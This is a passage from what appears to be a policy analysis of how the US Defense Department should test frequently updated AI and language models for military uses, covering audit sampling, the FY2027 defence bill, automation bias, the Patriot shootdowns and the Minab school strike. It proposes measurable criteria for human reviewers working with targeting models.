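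If the vendor marked 10% of the trials wrongly, the experts would find at least one mistake about 96% of the time. If it overlooked only three critical errors, they would find one only about 27% of the time:

1 − (269 × 268 × 267) ÷ (299 × 298 × 297) = 0.27

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, auditors would have to mark 189 of the 299 trials, which saves little more than a third of the work. This kind of audit can therefore expose careless testing, but it is poor at catching a few dangerous mistakes. It also can't reveal whether the vendor chose easy questions, or ran the test five times and reported the best result. Auditors can prevent selective questions by writing their own, and selective reporting by sending the questions through the interface themselves and recording every answer.

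For office tasks, vendor tests with a small audit should be enough. For targeting, the vendor's results can help testers find weaknesses, but people who don't work for the vendor should run the tests that decide whether a unit may use the model.

### Monitoring after the update

Another way to keep up is to test less before release and monitor the system more closely afterwards. But as the maintenance example showed, a monthly sample can easily miss a large rise in rare errors, and any errors it finds have already reached users.

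Running the new version in the background avoids the second problem. It answers the same requests as the old version, but users see only the old version's answers. If 100 units each requested ten summaries a day, the Department would have 1,000 pairs of summaries after one day. They would be based on real reports, with the bad scans and odd abbreviations that testers forget to include. Software could compare the places, times and unit names in each pair. If the versions disagreed in 60 pairs, experts would read those 60 and a random sample of the rest.

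The manual lists a similar method, differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault. Both versions may make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a match with a known correct answer, and the Department would still need some trials with known answers. It would also have to pay to run two models at once. Even so, comparing versions is probably the best way to test frequent updates to a tool that many people already use.

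### The House's plan for rapid deployment

Congress may soon set rules for updates. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill for the 2027 financial year (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The details below come from the text that a House subcommittee released in May (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Later amendments and negotiations with the Senate could change or remove them.

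Section 1512 would require a framework for deploying AI on platforms that many parts of the Department share, such as GenAI.mil. The framework's objective would be to deploy systems within 30 days after they become publicly available, which would give Hegseth's target a basis in law. The framework would include security tests, reuse of earlier security evidence, and a registry that tracks each system's versions, performance, security and compliance.

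The registry is the most useful part for testers. If it recorded which version had passed which test for which use, a unit could quickly check whether its test evidence was out of date, and one service could find another's results. The text only requires the registry to track "performance", so CDAO would have to decide how much detail to include.

The section also requires the framework to comply with all existing rules on testing. This will add little protection until the Department writes operational test procedures for generative AI, the kind of AI most likely to arrive through this framework.

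CDAO would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day objective. It would not have to measure whether an update made the system better or worse. Congress could fix this by adding a line that requires CDAO to report how many updates failed a regression test and how many reached users without being tested this way.

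Section 1513 deals more directly with dangerous uses. It would give the Department a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including target development. The new policies would need to include testing in proportion to the risk and procedures for quickly fielding a system after a "material" change to its software, model, data or setting. Because the text doesn't define a material change, a programme in a hurry could call a new model version a minor update. The Department should therefore name the changes that always count, starting with any replacement or retraining of the model.

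Section 1501 would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses and serious losses of performance. People who report in good faith would be protected from retaliation. If a problem called for a Department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that the fix was in place before anyone continued to use the system. The programme could spread news of a bad update much faster than separate tests at 40 offices, but only if users notice the errors.

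The House Armed Services Committee's text also calls for a list of test facilities across the country and allows the Department to set up regional test hubs. These would mostly help programmes that need a range to test drones or missiles. Testing a language model requires experts, realistic documents and an agreed way to mark the answers, which a new range would not provide.

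## Can human review make up for weak criteria?

Because so few testers are available, militaries may leave the checking to the people who use a model. Senior officers already present human review as a safeguard. DefenseScoop reported that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools could sift data in seconds but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

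There is a good argument for relying on human review, because a person can notice a mistake that no tester thought of, knows things the model doesn't, and is accountable for the decision. Review can also be used for any task, so the Department of Defense would not need a separate requirement for each of a language model's thousands of uses. In targeting, several people are involved. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes intelligence staff who build a database of possible targets and a list of sites not to strike, a specialist who matches targets with weapons, a lawyer who advises the commander, and planners who turn the results into orders.

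The benefit can be large. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of the targets it suggests, and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. (Both numbers are invented.)

errors that get through = 5% × (100% − 90%) = 0.5% of suggestions

If 5% of a model's suggestions are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, only 0.5% of suggestions are wrong and get through. That is as good as an unreviewed model that makes a tenth as many errors. But if reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 4% of suggestions are wrong and get through, so somebody has to measure the catch rate. A loose requirement for the model may be acceptable, but only if there is a strict one for the model and its reviewers together.

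### What reviewers need

Suppose an analyst on a night shift receives 60 suggested targets, each with coordinates and a paragraph of reasons written by a language model.

The analyst first needs enough time to check each target. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the list of 60 targets takes 20 hours. A commander who wants it in four hours has allowed four minutes per target.

The analyst also needs information that the model didn't use. If the model describes a building as a barracks because a database wrongly lists it as one, checking the same database won't reveal the mistake, but a recent photograph might.

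Skill matters too. The analyst has to know what a barracks looks like from above and what kinds of mistake this model makes.

Finally, the analyst must be free to reject targets. If accepting a target takes one click and rejecting it means writing an explanation for a colonel, the analyst will probably accept some doubtful ones. If time runs out before anyone has checked a target, it should stay off the list.

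These conditions are hard to meet together, because commanders usually adopt such tools to save time and staff.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were supervising them and their task was narrow and defined. The system had by then been in service for about 20 years.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success in its main job, defending against ballistic missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But the software also misidentified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

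The board found several causes. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so crews had little independent information. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine missile engagements.

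US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about 0.005%. But they carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. As with the launcher detector, a tiny error rate can produce a large share of false alarms when real targets are rare.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, examined why the operators did not prevent this. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who use them.) Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed operators would compensate, but no test verified this.

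The operators had almost nothing a reviewer needs. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the culture in Patriot units encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

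Putting people back in control proved difficult. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, and the Army later tested new software with a new command post. Hawley, who worked on that test, writes that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance.

### Experiments on people who check AI

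Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look and some features were hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

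In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the AI, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging for the military, though they still made this mistake about one time in 12.

Another result shows why review cannot replace testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% of the time when told that testing was still under way. Civilians hardly reacted. The cadets' response was sensible, since people should trust a well-tested system more, but it misled them because the description had no connection with accuracy in this experiment. Analysts who hear that a language model has "passed testing", when it has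 passed only a security review, could make the same mistake.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, which is roughly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

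But reviewers can reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew overrode it.

The experiment has limits. Cadets aren't experienced analysts, no lives were at stake, and the advice was a single word instead of a page of fluent text. The experiment also couldn't measure what people miss when a system raises no alarm. The researchers think military training explains the cadets' better results, but they didn't test this. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults, suggests that more general knowledge of AI doesn't always help, because people who know a little can be overconfident.

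Checking a language model's report may be harder than checking one word. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Journal peer review is a rough civilian comparison, since reviewers look for errors in well-written papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers inserted eight weaknesses into a medical manuscript. The 221 reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. Those reviewers were experts, and most presumably had far more than four minutes.

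Better models may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an old model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so errors get through in 1% of cases. A new model is wrong in only 2% of cases, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 40% of its errors. Errors then get through in 1.2% of cases, slightly more than with the old model.

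### Speed and accuracy in the Iran campaign

The war that began on 28 February 2026 greatly increased the pressure on human review. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 355 a day.

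Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. The Decoder relays the Post's report that Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that included Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Defense One argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly and mainly made it easier for staff to use Maven's other components, some of which are older than any language model.

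These accounts are partly compatible, because a suggestion from Maven need not have come from Claude. The Post's figure of 1,000 is also the number of targets struck. Kane and Chaudhry go further, writing that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets.

The speed is well documented, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, and staff had probably prepared a large share of the targets before the war. If staff had checked each target for 30 minutes that day, the work would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. A large headquarters could do that, but no public figures show whether it happened.

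The length of human reviews for Israel's Lavender system is similarly uncertain. Kane and Chaudhry cite the +972 Magazine report that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the system flagged, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

Much less is known about accuracy. Maven's published recognition scores predate the campaign, and a count of strikes does not show how many suggested targets were wrong or how many of those errors the reviewers caught. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because people can quickly validate its labels. That may be true, but CSIS gives no figure for how often people spot a wrong label. Even the share of suggestions that reviewers rejected would help, because if they rejected none of 1,000, the review was probably a formality.

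### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role in the strike was still unresolved.

US press reports in September described some of the inquiry's findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes its account to Bloomberg and officials involved in the inquiry. The headline goes too far, because the article also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes.

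The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays more detail in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence.

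This evidence does not justify counting the strike as an AI error. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but a system can pass on a bad record without misreading it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. If so, human approval did not prevent the mistake.

The case does show how several checks can amount to one. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they work from independent information, both miss an error only 4% of the time:

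20% × 20% = 4%

If both rely on the same outdated record, they will miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

There also seems to have been no agreement about who had to check for old data. A written requirement could have settled this, for example by requiring the platform to flag every suggested target whose latest confirmed image is more than 90 days old. Testers could check this with 300 deliberately outdated records.

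Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI checks could help if they compare the database with other sources, such as recent commercial images. A second model reading the same database would help much less, and models also tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

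### Measuring the person and the model together

Testers can set success criteria for the whole team of people and software. The most informative trial has some analysts work with the tool and others without it on the same cases, whose right answers the testers know. Suppose a large trial with 10% bad candidates, such as schools and abandoned bases, gives these results:

| | Analysts alone | Analysts with the model |
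|---|---|---|
| Bad candidates approved | 8% | 10% |
| Valid targets rejected | 10% | 5.6% |
| All decisions correct | 90.2% | 94% |
| Time per candidate | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |

The model makes the analysts five times faster and improves their overall accuracy. But they approve more bad candidates, which is the error most likely to kill civilians.

Faster review makes this worse. In 100 hours, analysts working alone check 200 candidates, 20 of which are bad, and approve an average of 1.6 bad ones. With the model, they check 1,000 candidates and approve ten bad ones. The error rate rises by only a quarter, but the number of errors rises about sixfold because analysts check five times as many candidates. The criteria should therefore limit wrong approvals per day as well as per candidate.

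Planted errors, such as a wrong grid reference or a school labelled as a depot, are again the most direct way to measure the error detection rate. If analysts catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%. The errors should come from several analysts and resemble the model's real mistakes. They should also be rare, because people who expect an error in every third case will look harder than they would at work. At one planted error per 50 cases, a test with 46 errors requires 2,300 cases, or 230 hours of review at six minutes per case. Testers should plant errors only in exercises, because one that reached a real strike list could be disastrous.

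Review time needs its own criterion. Testers could repeat the trial at 20, six and two minutes per case. If analysts catch 95% of errors at 20 minutes, 90% at six and 50% at two, the unit has reason to limit each analyst to ten cases an hour. A minimum time on screen would be a poor substitute, because an analyst can leave a page open without reading it. Kane and Chaudhry also want experiments that measure how closely operators check a system's output at the pace of real operations.

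The trial could also test whether analysts are free to refuse. In some sessions, a senior officer could press them for a quick answer, and testers could see whether the analysts still rejected the planted errors.

Hawley also warns, based on Patriot, that questionnaires cannot replace measured performance, because operators who are new to a system don't know what they are missing. And if testers use poorly trained crews, they can't tell whether the system or the training caused a failure. The Patriot evaluators had no authority to make the Army's training commands fix the problems they found, so a test plan should name who will make sure problems are fixed.

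The Department of Defense already asks for much of this when a system is task-specific. Its operational test manual requires every test plan to include a strategy for evaluating "human-machine teaming". Testers must assess how users handle unexpected behaviour, how effective people and the system are together, and how often the system does things it was not supposed to do. The manual also calls for quantitative measurements of operators' mental and physical state, and for simulations of rare and dangerous conditions. Testers could safely plant errors in these simulations.

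Under the manual, each programme decides how many errors users must catch and how quickly they may work. The manual excludes generative AI, so it covers a model that detects vehicles in Maven's images but not a language model that summarises those detections for a commander. Testers could still use the same measures for the language model, though they would need realistic cases, known answers and ordinary analysts.
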